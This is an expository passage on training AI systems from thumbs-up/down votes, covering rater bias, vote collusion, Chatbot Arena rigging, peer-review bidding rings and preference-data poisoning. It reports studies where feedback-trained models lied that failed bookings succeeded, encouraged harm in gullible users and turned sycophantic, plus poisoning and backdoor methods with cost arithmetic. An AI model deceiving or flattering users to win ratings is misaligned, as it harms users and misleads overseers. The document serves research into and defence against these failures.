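Swapping the roles of good and bad would correct for false good votes. The organiser would need a set of outputs known to be bad and an estimate of how many of the good votes were false. The subtraction also assumes that the falsely praised outputs resemble bad outputs in general. That might be true if the raters were careless, but not if they favoured particular authors.

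### Raters with different standards

When lenient and strict raters judge different outputs, a reward model can mistake leniency for quality. The remedy is to let the threshold t differ between raters, written here as a leniency term b = −t:

P(good) = σ(r(x, y) + b).

Training estimates these terms together with the reward model. To score new outputs, the developer drops b and keeps only r.

In the invented example below, output X is better than output Y, but strict raters judged X and lenient raters judged Y.

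| | True quality | Raters' leniency b | Good rate | Score without the correction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output X | 1 | −1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Output Y | 0 | +1 | 73% | 1 | 0 |

The correction correctly ranks X above Y, which otherwise scores higher because its raters are easier to please. But the leniency terms can't be estimated from these votes alone, since X's raters might be strict or X might be mediocre, so both groups also have to judge some of the same outputs. Suppose that on a third output, the strict raters vote good 27% of the time and the lenient ones 73%. The log-odds are −1 and +1, so the two groups differ by 2 in leniency. Fixing the average leniency at zero then gives the values in the table. In a large project, outputs that the reward model treats as similar can partly stand in for shared ones, but assigning some outputs to many raters is safer.

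The correction also gives a lenient rater's rare bad votes more influence than their usual good ones. With b = 4 and a score of 0, a bad vote pushes the score down with a force of 0.98, while a good vote pushes it up with a force of 0.02. If a rater has never voted bad, the best-fitting b is infinite. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for extreme values of b.

Each rater has a single leniency term that applies to every output, so it can correct for a rater who is generous to everyone but not for one who is generous only to certain authors. BCO and KTO, as published, have no per-rater term. BCO uses one δ for all raters, although a developer who knows who cast each vote could replace it with δ − b, where b is that rater's leniency.

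### Hard prompts and lopsided votes

A chatbot that writes well but codes badly will get most of its good votes on writing prompts and most of its bad votes on coding prompts. A separate reward model trained on these votes may therefore score every coding answer lower. This does little harm at the final training stage, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the ideal system. It does harm when developers compare scores across prompts. For example, if they keep only training examples that score above some cut-off, they may throw away most of the coding examples.

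Methods that train directly on votes have more trouble with hard prompts. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so training can't make every answer less likely. If raters mark every coding answer they see as bad, training shifts probability to answers nobody has rated, which may be no better.

BCO reduces this problem with a weight w(x), which is the chance that a vote on a prompt like x is good divided by the chance that it is bad. Suppose writing prompts get 80 good votes and 20 bad ones, and coding prompts get 20 good votes and 80 bad ones. Each bad vote then counts 4 times on a writing prompt and 0.25 times on a coding prompt. The weighted bad votes total 80 for writing and 20 for coding, which matches the good votes in each subject.

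Jung and colleagues tested the weights by taking most of the good examples from one collection of prompts and most of the bad examples from another. On the second collection, KTO and the unweighted version of BCO made the model worse than before training, while the weighted version still improved it. In a more realistic test, a small model trained with the plain logistic loss beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. This rose to 13.8% with δ alone, 14.8% with the weights alone, and 16.2% with both.

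In the example above, the weighting gives writing four times as much total weight as coding, so the system learns least from the subject where it needs the most help. The researchers also tried the reverse, giving more weight to good votes on hard prompts. This worked best on one of their three datasets but did worse than no weighting on another.

The good rate can also be lopsided across a whole dataset. If 95% of votes are good, a reward model that predicts 95% for every output is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell outputs apart. Its average loss is only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% on evenly split votes, so a low loss is weak evidence that a model can distinguish better outputs from worse ones. A better test is how often the model scores a randomly chosen output with a good vote above one with a bad vote, which would be 50% by chance.

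Developers can give the rarer votes more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing KTO's weights so that the total weight on good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the total on bad ones. They removed up to 90% of the good examples from a dataset, increased the weight on those that remained (λ_D) to compensate, and still got better results than DPO. When raters are lenient, bad votes are the scarce ones. If 95% of votes are good, the same rule gives each bad vote the weight of 13 to 19 good ones, so a careless bad vote does as much damage as that many careless good votes.

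An imbalance between good and bad labels can also distort a method's reference point. If good outputs average +1, bad outputs average −1, and there are ten bad outputs for every good one, the overall average is −0.82, but the midpoint between the two group averages is 0. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* therefore keeps a running average for each group and uses their midpoint as the reference point. When the researchers used 1.5 times as many bad texts as good ones and the user had little history, training without separate averages did worse than fine-tuning on the user's texts alone.

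### When users reward the wrong answers

None of these corrections helps when most raters honestly prefer a worse answer. Two cases show what can happen when developers train on systematically skewed votes, whatever the cause of the skew. Neither involved collusion, since each user, real or simulated, voted on their own reaction and independently of the others.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes the first case, a set of experiments with simulated users. One language model played a therapist, a booking assistant, an adviser on risky choices or a partner in political discussion. A second model played the user and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the first model on them with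 KTO, and repeated the process with new conversations.

The trained models learned to get good ratings by harmful means. The booking assistant, whose software always failed, learned to claim that bookings had gone through. The therapist model encouraged drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear it. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else.

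The honest 98% of users couldn't outvote the gullible 2% because the two groups wrote different prompts. The ideal system's answer to a prompt depends only on how answers to that prompt were scored, so honest votes on other prompts don't protect a gullible user. Paid raters are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. In one setting, the flattery score improved as the harmful behaviour grew. Mixing in data that rewarded harmless answers made little difference. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped only partly. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them. The therapist became extremely harmful even though the filter eventually removed almost all of its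 conversations, apparently because the mildly harmful ones that remained had higher ratings than the harmless ones.

The experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but they don't measure how often it would with real people. Williams and Carroll wrote the instructions that made some of the simulated users gullible, and another AI model judged which conversations were harmful. Their models had at most 27 billion parameters.

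About six months later, a milder problem with real votes appeared in an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In OpenAI's account, the reward signal from users' thumbs was one of several changes, alongside changes to memory and newer training data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.25, the candid answer wins by 1.05 to 0.90. If the weight rises to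 0.75 and both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 1.30 to 1.15.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of vote used in the new reward signal, so the trial was likely to share that signal's bias. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

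It is uncertain how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of training with and without the new signal. Later research suggests that votes are only one source of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Every model was inclined to accept a claim in the prompt even before it was trained as an assistant. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model trained as an assistant.

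Even that later training need not involve votes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often SmolLM3, a small open model, validated the user's feelings or views. Among people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, the rate rose from 4.7% to 62.0% when the model was fine-tuned on example answers, which uses no votes or comparisons.

Reward models can also favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model had favoured the correct answer and added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. The reward models switched to the wrong answer between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The researchers then tried to remove the part of each model's internal representation that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing. This cut one model's switching rate from 36.5% to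 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised another model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on a different set.

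## What a colluding group does to the learned reward

A colluding group chooses which outputs gain from its votes, whereas the users whose votes helped make ChatGPT flatter them had not planned that result. Simple arithmetic gives the effect on a single output, but the larger risk is that the reward model learns to favour whatever the group's chosen outputs have in common.

### How far false votes move a good rate

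Suppose honest raters vote good on an output with probability p. A group casts a share ε of the votes on that output, and all of the group's votes are good. The good rate becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε = p + ε(1 − p).

Inflation therefore raises the approval rates of bad outputs most, because more of their votes change from bad to good. With ε = 20%, an approval rate of 10% among honest raters becomes 28% overall, while a rate of 90% becomes only 92%.

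Take two outputs with honest good rates of 0.7 and 0.4. If the group inflates only the worse one, the two draw level when 0.4 + 0.6ε = 0.7, which gives ε = 50%. If the group also casts the same share of the votes on the better output, all of them bad, the two draw level when 0.4 + 0.6ε = 0.7(1 − ε). The group then needs only about 23%. For honest rates p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the higher, the swap points are

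(p₁ − p₂) / (1 − p₂) for inflation alone, and (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂) for inflation with downvoting.

| Honest good rates | Share needed, inflating the worse output only | Share needed, also voting the better one down |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% and 40% | 17% | 9% |
| 98% and 95% | 60% | 3% |

In the last row, nearly every vote is already good, so extra good votes change little, but a few false bad votes are enough to greatly lower an excellent output's score. In a project with strong outputs or lenient raters, raters like F in the invented table, who voted down two good rivals, can therefore do more harm than raters like A and B, who praised each other.

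These shares are of the votes on one output, not of all votes in the dataset. A group that makes up 2% of the raters can cast most of the votes on a few outputs if its members choose what they judge. With three votes per output, as in HelpSteer2, a single member casts a third of them. One member voting on each of two outputs is enough, on average, to reverse their order when their honest rates are 0.7 and 0.4.

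If the group casts a share ε of the votes on every output and always votes "good", the outputs keep their order, but the gap between their rates of good votes is multiplied by 1 − ε. With ε = 30%, rates of 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.79 and 0.58, so the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.21. Separating these outputs by two standard errors takes 20 honest votes on each. The group's votes don't help, so the organiser has to collect 29 votes on each output to get 20 honest ones.

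Inflation compresses differences in the reward model's scores more among bad outputs than among good ones. The score is the logarithm of the odds of a good vote, and inflation changes those odds from O to (O + ε) / (1 − ε). An output that no honest rater would approve still has odds of ε / (1 − ε), so with ε = 10%, no output can score below −2.2. Two terrible outputs with qualities of −4 and −3 receive scores only 0.24 apart, while the scores of two good ones with qualities of 2 and 3 stay 0.99 apart. The model is therefore less able to distinguish poor outputs from terrible ones, though it can still separate good from excellent.

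### When the organiser takes a majority vote

An organiser can collect several votes on each output and keep only the majority's verdict. With honest raters this works well. Suppose five raters each wrongly approve a bad output 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them make the mistake, which has a probability of

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 5.8%.

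Now suppose two of the five raters collude and always approve it. A majority then approves it if at least one of the three honest raters makes a mistake, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The probability of majority approval is 18.1% with one colluder and 100% with three.

Adding raters makes a wrong majority less likely only if the colluders' share, ε, is below 37.5%. At that share, the expected good rate of this bad output, which is 0.2 + 0.8ε by the inflation formula, reaches one half. Above it, adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. If 5 of 25 raters collude, the majority wrongly approves the output 3.2% of the time. If 10 of 25 collude, it does so 60% of the time, which is more often than when 2 of 5 collude.

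The share of votes a colluding group needs also depends on the output, because honest raters' mistakes add to the group's votes. If honest raters wrongly approve an output 40% of the time, perhaps because it is fluent and the mistake is hard to spot, the group needs only 17% of the votes to win a majority.

Training on majority verdicts increases the group's effect on the learned score. A three-to-two verdict enters the dataset as a plain "good", with no record of the two objections. In the example with two colluders, a model trained on individual votes would give the bad output a score of about 0.1, compared with −1.4 without collusion. A model trained on majority verdicts would give it about 0, compared with −2.8. The change is larger because honest majority verdicts separate good outputs from bad ones more clearly than individual votes do, and two colluders remove nearly all of that separation.

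### Whether a coarse scale limits the damage

A good-or-bad scale gives no more protection against a colluder's extreme vote than a graded scale does, because changing one of n votes moves the average by at most 1/n of the range on any scale. With ten raters, changing a vote from bad to good raises the share of good ratings by 10 percentage points. Changing a 0 to a 4 on a five-point scale raises the average by 0.4, which is also a tenth of the range.

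The gap between honest raters' average scores for two outputs depends on the scale. Suppose raters score two similar outputs from 0 to 4. For the better one, 10% of honest raters give a 1, 60% a 2 and 30% a 3. For the worse one, 30% give a 1, 60% a 2 and 10% a 3. The averages are 2.2 and 1.8, only a tenth of the range apart. A colluding group that gives the worse output 4s can make the averages equal with 18% of the votes, or with 9% if it also gives the better output 0s.

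If the organiser asks for good or bad instead, and the raters who would have given a 2 split evenly, the good rates are 60% and 40%. The group now needs 33% of the votes, or 17% if it also downvotes. The coarse scale helps here because honest raters had been bunching in the middle while the colluders used the ends, and with only two options everyone has to use the ends.

Good-or-bad ratings lose this advantage over graded ratings when honest raters already use the whole graded scale, and they are easier to manipulate when both outputs are well above the line between good and bad. If honest raters call one output good 98% of the time and the other 95%, colluders can reverse the ranking with 3% of the votes. They would need 9% if the outputs averaged 3.6 and 3.2 on the graded scale.

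A coarse scale also makes false votes harder to notice. Suppose honest raters would give a mediocre output a 4, the top mark, 2% of the time but would call it good 40% of the time. A colluder who always gives the top mark is 50 times as likely as an honest rater to give it a 4, but only 2.5 times as likely to vote good. On the graded scale, colluders can avoid notice by giving 3s, but a 3 raises an average of 1.8 only about half as fast as a 4 does. On the good-or-bad scale, they don't have to weaken their votes to avoid notice, because honest raters often vote good too.

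Both kinds of summary can depend heavily on which raters the organiser counts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets and removed the raters who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Nothing suggests that these raters colluded, but their inconsistency leaned in one direction, which was enough to change the result.

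### How the reward model spreads the inflation

A reward model takes the prompt and the output as input, without information about who voted for the output. If the colluding group's outputs share some feature, such as a stock phrase, a layout or a recommended brand, the model can predict the inflated votes by scoring outputs with that feature higher. Every later output with the feature then gets a higher score too, whoever wrote it.

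For example, suppose outputs with a certain phrase deserve a good rate of 40%, and the group casts 30% of all votes on these outputs, all of them "good". Their good rate rises to 58%, and the model's score for them rises by 0.73. By the previous section's formula, the ideal trained system then writes each of these outputs exp(0.73 / β) times as often relative to the others, or about 1,450 times as often when β = 0.1. If the outputs were otherwise equally good and the phrase appeared in 1% of them before training, it would appear in about 94% afterwards. With β = 0.5, it would appear in about 4%.

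The inflation now depends on the group's share of votes on all outputs containing the phrase, including outputs by outsiders. If the phrase is common, honest votes on outsiders' outputs dilute the inflation, but there are no such votes if only the group uses it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let p be the share of answers to a prompt that have some trait before training. Give each answer the weight exp(r / β), where r is its learned score. Let m₁ be the average weight of the answers with the trait, m₀ the average weight of the rest, and m the average over all answers. Ideal training changes the trait's share by

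p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m.

So training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight than answers without it. If the model never shows the trait before training, p is zero and training can't select it. When β is small, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate m₁, the average weight of answers with the trait, so the trait can spread even if answers with it score lower on average.

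Shapira and colleagues applied the theorem to flattery, where the trait is agreeing with a user's mistake. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

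The proposed correction subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. A developer could do the same for a trait that a colluding group promotes, but would first have to identify the trait.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how strongly a reward model can reward an irrelevant feature. They trained a language model so that, on certain prompts, its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, judging only helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers kept the best and worst as a pair. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

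Given two new answers that were similar except for the keyword, the reward model trained on these pairs scored the one with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, the judge, chose the answer without the keyword in 79.4% of such comparisons, so the preference did not come from the judge. When the researchers trained the language model on the learned scores, the share of its answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to about 100%.

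Nobody in this experiment voted dishonestly, and the link between keyword and preference came from real differences in quality. A colluding group creates the link with its votes, but the reward model is trained on the same pattern either way. The experiment is therefore relevant to collusion, even though it used pairwise comparisons.

The 100% figure overstates the effect of biased votes alone, because the language model had learned to put the keyword in its better answers. With two ordinary models that had not learned this, the same preference data raised the keyword's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. However, in a test that selected the highest-scoring of several answers, the bias appeared once tilted pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset.

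Hahm and colleagues also tried three types of reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. With one, the keyword's share still reached 100%. The other two held it to 59% and 67%, but the answers also improved much less. A model that can't separate the feature from quality can't suppress the feature without losing some quality too.

### Experiments with planted votes

The closest evidence on good-or-bad ratings comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a chatbot user who can write prompts and upvote or downvote answers but cannot edit them. The user led the chatbot to produce sometimes a true statement and sometimes a false one, then upvoted the false one. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture using KTO.

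One false claim was about an invented animal called a wag. In a two-option question, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how closely the planted prompts resembled the test question. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer relying on such a test would not have noticed the change in the model's answers.

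KTO's tendency to ignore votes that contradict what a system has learned gave little protection against the planted votes. Every answer begins training with a score of zero, where KTO responds to votes most strongly, so the planted votes could take effect before the system had learned anything that contradicted them.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 planted examples, it reverted to its earlier knowledge about the animal and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were planted, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception. After the planted votes favoured a version that skips a security check, 60% of the model's solutions contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes strengthen a model's existing tendencies more easily than they replace its knowledge.

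They also repeated the wag experiment with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but the numbers don't support that. The model chose the false claim about 11% of the time in two-option questions and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. So the problem isn't unique to KTO, but its size may depend heavily on the training method.

Adding honest votes barely helped. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of planted votes matters more than their share of the dataset. But the ordinary examples came from a general collection of prompts, so few of them could have contradicted the false claims. In the inflation formula, ε was small across the dataset but close to 100% on the topic of the false claims. So the experiment does not test whether honest votes on the same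 topic would have cancelled the false ones.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) quantifies the dependence on honest votes for a simplified form of DPO. A group wants the system to learn particular weights, and it can only reverse the labels of existing comparisons. At the group's target, the honest data pull the weights back with a total force G. Reversing one label changes the force by at most 2β, so the group has to reverse at least G / 2β labels. Even that many may not be enough, and possibly no set of reversals can reach the target.

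Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the number of comparisons a group needs to add is proportional to the size of the original dataset. This is compatible with the apparently conflicting result in *LLM Hypnosis* if G comes only from votes that bear on the target behaviour, because few of the ordinary examples in that experiment were relevant to it.

A group that understood the reward model could achieve the same effect with fewer false labels than a careless group. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, treat the score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Labels then affect the learned weights only through one total per feature. If there are far more comparisons than features, many patterns of false labels produce the same totals, and the group can pick the one with the fewest false labels. The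 calculation assumes that the group sees all the data and can adjust the probability of each label exactly. Ordinary raters can do neither, so the result is a worst case.

Other experiments on pairwise comparisons report effects at even smaller shares. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which planted comparisons making up 0.5% of DPO training data were enough to install a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. It also cites one in which attackers who chose their targets carefully needed to reverse only 0.3% of the labels. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), *PoisonBench* found that the effect grows with the logarithm of the planted share. If so, going from 0.1% to 1% adds about as much damage as going from 1% to 10%.

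Random mistakes have to be far more common than planted votes to do serious harm. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, reversed randomly chosen labels in a high-quality set of comparisons. The resulting reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% with 20% of labels reversed and to 60.6% with 40%. Guessing would score 50%. If a share f of the labels is wrong at random, every preference's distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2f, but no preference reverses unless f exceeds one half. This damage spreads across all topics and shows up on an ordinary benchmark. Planted votes all push in one direction on one topic, so a few can do serious harm and a general test can miss them.

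A defence against random mistakes may not work against collusion. Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models side by side, with each learning from the comparisons that best fitted the other's current predictions. With 40% of labels reversed, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 69.4%. The method relies on false labels being hard to fit, but colluding raters who consistently favour one feature produce labels that are easy to fit, so the two models might well keep them.

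### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It uses these votes to rank the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers and their supporters have a reason to cheat.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated how far a colluding group could raise a model's ranking, using a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. In the simplest simulation, the group knew which model wrote each answer and had 20,000 chances to vote, a little over 1% of the total. When it voted for its favourite whenever that model appeared and otherwise abstained, the favourite rose about 4 places. The group abstained most of the time because any one model appears in fewer than 2% of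 comparisons.

A group that votes strategically in every comparison lifts its favourite model by about 10 places. The models' scores are connected through their shared opponents, so a vote between two other models can lower the score of a rival just above the favourite. Min and colleagues found that hundreds of such votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. When other users cast 100,000 honest votes at the same time, the favourite's gain shrank by only about one place.

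These gains in rank look larger than the underlying changes in score, because many models are nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. A reward model is less sensitive to near-ties, because training responds to the size of the difference between two scores, and swapping two nearly equal outputs does little harm. But false ratings also affect a reward model's scores for new outputs, which false votes on Chatbot Arena don't do.

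Anonymity is weak protection against this kind of rigging. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recounts how its research team warned Chatbot Arena in August 2024 that outsiders could identify the models from their answers with very high accuracy. In a smaller test with 25 models, Min and colleagues made their simulated group guess the models' identities, and the favourite still climbed 3 to 5 places on average. Rankings of image generators have the same weakness. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026), the researchers correctly identified which of 22 models had made an image about 85% of the time, for around $5 per image.

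Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest strategy. A statistical test for unusual voters caught some of the other strategies, but a group could evade it by mixing in ordinary votes, which reduced its gain by less than 15%. The third defence discarded any vote that contradicted a confident prediction from past results. Even with this filter at its strictest setting, the strategic group's favoured model climbed at least six places, and the filter would also have discarded honest votes for a model that had improved.

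## Why human raters inflate one another's ratings

The simulated groups on Chatbot Arena voted together because the researchers programmed them to. Real raters need a reason to trade favours and a way to make sure the other side keeps its promise. The best-documented case is academic peer review, where many of the researchers who judge a conference's papers have also submitted their own.

Peer reviewers give graded scores, often from 1 to 10, which conferences use to decide which papers to accept, not to train a reward model. Peer review is therefore a better guide to why raters collude than to how much their collusion would damage a learned reward.

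### A deal between strangers

In August 2026, AAAI, an association that runs one of the largest AI conferences, announced evidence of a possible scheme in which authors arranged, outside the conference's website, to review each other's papers (AAAI, 2026). AAAI noted that such pairings also happen by chance, but it introduced a rule to restrict them.

The scheme depends on how conferences assign reviewers. For its 2026 conference, AAAI matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers, far too many to match by hand. Conferences of this size typically ask reviewers to bid on the papers they want to review, then combine the bids with a score for how closely each paper's text matches the reviewer's past work. Bidding takes almost no effort, and the conference can't check whether the interest is genuine.

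*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts on social platforms in which people offer to bid on each other's papers and give a high score to any they are assigned to review. The two sides are usually strangers, so the conference's checks for conflicts of interest find nothing. The paper doesn't count the posts, so it is unclear how common such deals are.

They model the deal as a game with four stages: someone posts an offer, the two sides exchange paper numbers, each side bids, and each side writes a review if the conference assigns it the other's paper. The last stage shows why the deal looks unstable. Suppose a reviewer values an inflated review of their own paper at 100. Writing one for the partner takes extra effort worth 40, because the review has to survive a discussion with honest reviewers. If the chance of being caught is 1% and the punishment is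 a loss of 500, the expected penalty is 5. When both sides get each other's papers, the reviewer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner inflates | Partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inflates | 55 | −45 |
| Reviewer is honest | 100 | 0 |

The reviewer does 45 better by being honest, whatever the partner does. Raising the value of an inflated review from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change this, because that benefit depends only on what the partner writes. So each side can expect an honest review from the other and has no reason to bid. Without bids, exchanging paper numbers would achieve nothing and would give a stranger proof of misconduct. If the two sides deal only once, we would therefore expect no one to make the offer.

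### What makes the deal last

Xing and Brian explain the posts by what happens after the reviews are in. Conferences send authors the reviews of their papers, so each side can see whether a favour arrived. Major deadlines come every two or three months, so someone who cheats loses future favours. The recruitment groups also persist from one conference to the next, and members can name anyone who accepted a favour and returned an honest score. (Reviewers are normally anonymous to authors, so this assumes that partners can tell which review was whose.)

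Whether the deal lasts depends on how much the partners care about future rounds. Let δ be the value today of a favour due at the next deadline, as a share of its full value. It reflects impatience and the chance that the partnership ends before then. Let B be the benefit of an inflated review, W the effort of writing one, d the chance of detection, S the punishment, C the loss from using up a bid, and a the chance that a bid wins the assignment.

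In each round, a partner expects to gain g = aB and to pay w = a(dS + W) + C. Someone who cheats saves w now but loses the net gain g − w in every later round, which is worth δ(g − w) / (1 − δ) today. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if δ is at least w / g, or

δ ≥ (dS + W) / B + C / (aB).

In Xing and Brian's simulations, a plain bid won the assignment 31% of the time. With that win rate, C = 2 and the numbers from the table, the threshold is 0.51. Xing and Brian assume δ is about 0.85, which is above the threshold, so the deal can last. If a language model reduces the writing effort from 40 to 8, the threshold falls to 0.19.

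In a simulated population of 20,000 reviewers, the same reduction in effort raised the share who could sustain collusion from 68% to 92%. Both figures depend on how much the benefit varies between people, which Xing and Brian had to guess. With other guesses, the share for handwritten reviews ranged from 52% to 87%.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest chance of detection at which the deal survives:

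d ≤ (δB − W − C/a) / S.

In the example, inflating ratings stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection per inflated review reaches about 7.7% for handwritten reviews and 14% for machine-assisted ones. Using their own settings, Xing and Brian calculated a threshold of 11.3%, but collusion broke down at 7.9% in their simulated population, where colluders competed for the same assignments and larger groups were easier to detect. Improving a detector without reaching the threshold catches more colluders but leaves collusion worthwhile for the rest. The threshold is uncertain because it assumes a punishment of five times the benefit, and halving that punishment would double the threshold.

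The patience formula also makes collusion look easier than it is, because it assumes that partners always notice a missing bid. A partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and lost. Partners could agree to end the deal after several missed assignments in a row. In the example, they would have to tolerate seven misses to keep the chance of an unlucky streak below 10%. But if reviews are handwritten, tolerating more than four makes it profitable to stop bidding, so no such rule works. With machine-assisted reviews, the limit rises to ten, and partners can enforce the deal.

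*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2025) showed that colluders can also improve their chance of assignment by exploiting the text-matching score, even at a conference without bidding. When Xing and Brian added text-matching manipulation to a plain bid, their simulated chance of assignment rose from 31% to 86%. Randomised assignment, by contrast, makes missed assignments more common and harder to interpret.

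### Damage that averages hide

Xing and Brian then simulated a conference with 6,000 papers, three reviews per paper and a 25% acceptance rate. Joining a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points, from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain is small mainly because only about 27% of these colluders' bids won the assignment, so a successful bid must have added around 12 points. Groups of four gained the most, at 4.8 points. In larger groups, members competed with one another for the same three places on each paper.

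When 5% of reviewers colluded in pairs, they pushed 51 honest papers off the accepted list. When they used a more elaborate strategy, favouring each other in a loop and manipulating the text matching, they displaced 70. That is nearly 5% of the 1,500 accepted papers, yet the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. On average, each replacement paper was about 0.04 standard deviations worse than the paper it displaced.

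The average quality of accepted papers barely changes because an inflated score only affects the decision on a borderline paper, which then replaces another of almost the same quality. Researchers whose papers are displaced still lose their place at the conference. Xing and Brian matched the size of the conference and its scores to public data, but conferences don't publish bids, so nobody has checked these estimates against a real case.

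In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 140 AI agents the research profiles of real people and asked them to bid on and review 100 invented papers. In some runs all the agents were honest. In others, the researchers put about 18 or 47 of the 92 agents who were also authors into groups of two or three and told them to bid as high as possible on their partners' papers and review them favourably. The papers and the assignment procedure stayed the same. Because the agents were told to collude, the experiment can show the effects of collusion, but not why people start colluding.

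Colluders who bid as instructed got a given partner's paper to review 62–64% of the time, compared with 18–23% when the same agents bid honestly. They then scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The average score rose by 0.84 to 0.89 points for papers that reached at least one colluding partner, and hardly changed for targeted papers that didn't.

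| | All honest | About 18 colluders | About 47 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review score | 4.34 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Pearson correlation with reference quality | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Reference top 30 papers also in the reviewers' top 30 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 22.9 |

The correlation fell only modestly, by about as much as it typically varied between runs. It fell no further when the number of colluders more than doubled, although the average score kept rising. Raising every paper's score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation, so much of the inflation can go undetected when collusion is widespread. The reference scores are also a weak standard of quality, because they came from an AI grader that used the same language model as the reviewers and read only titles and abstracts.

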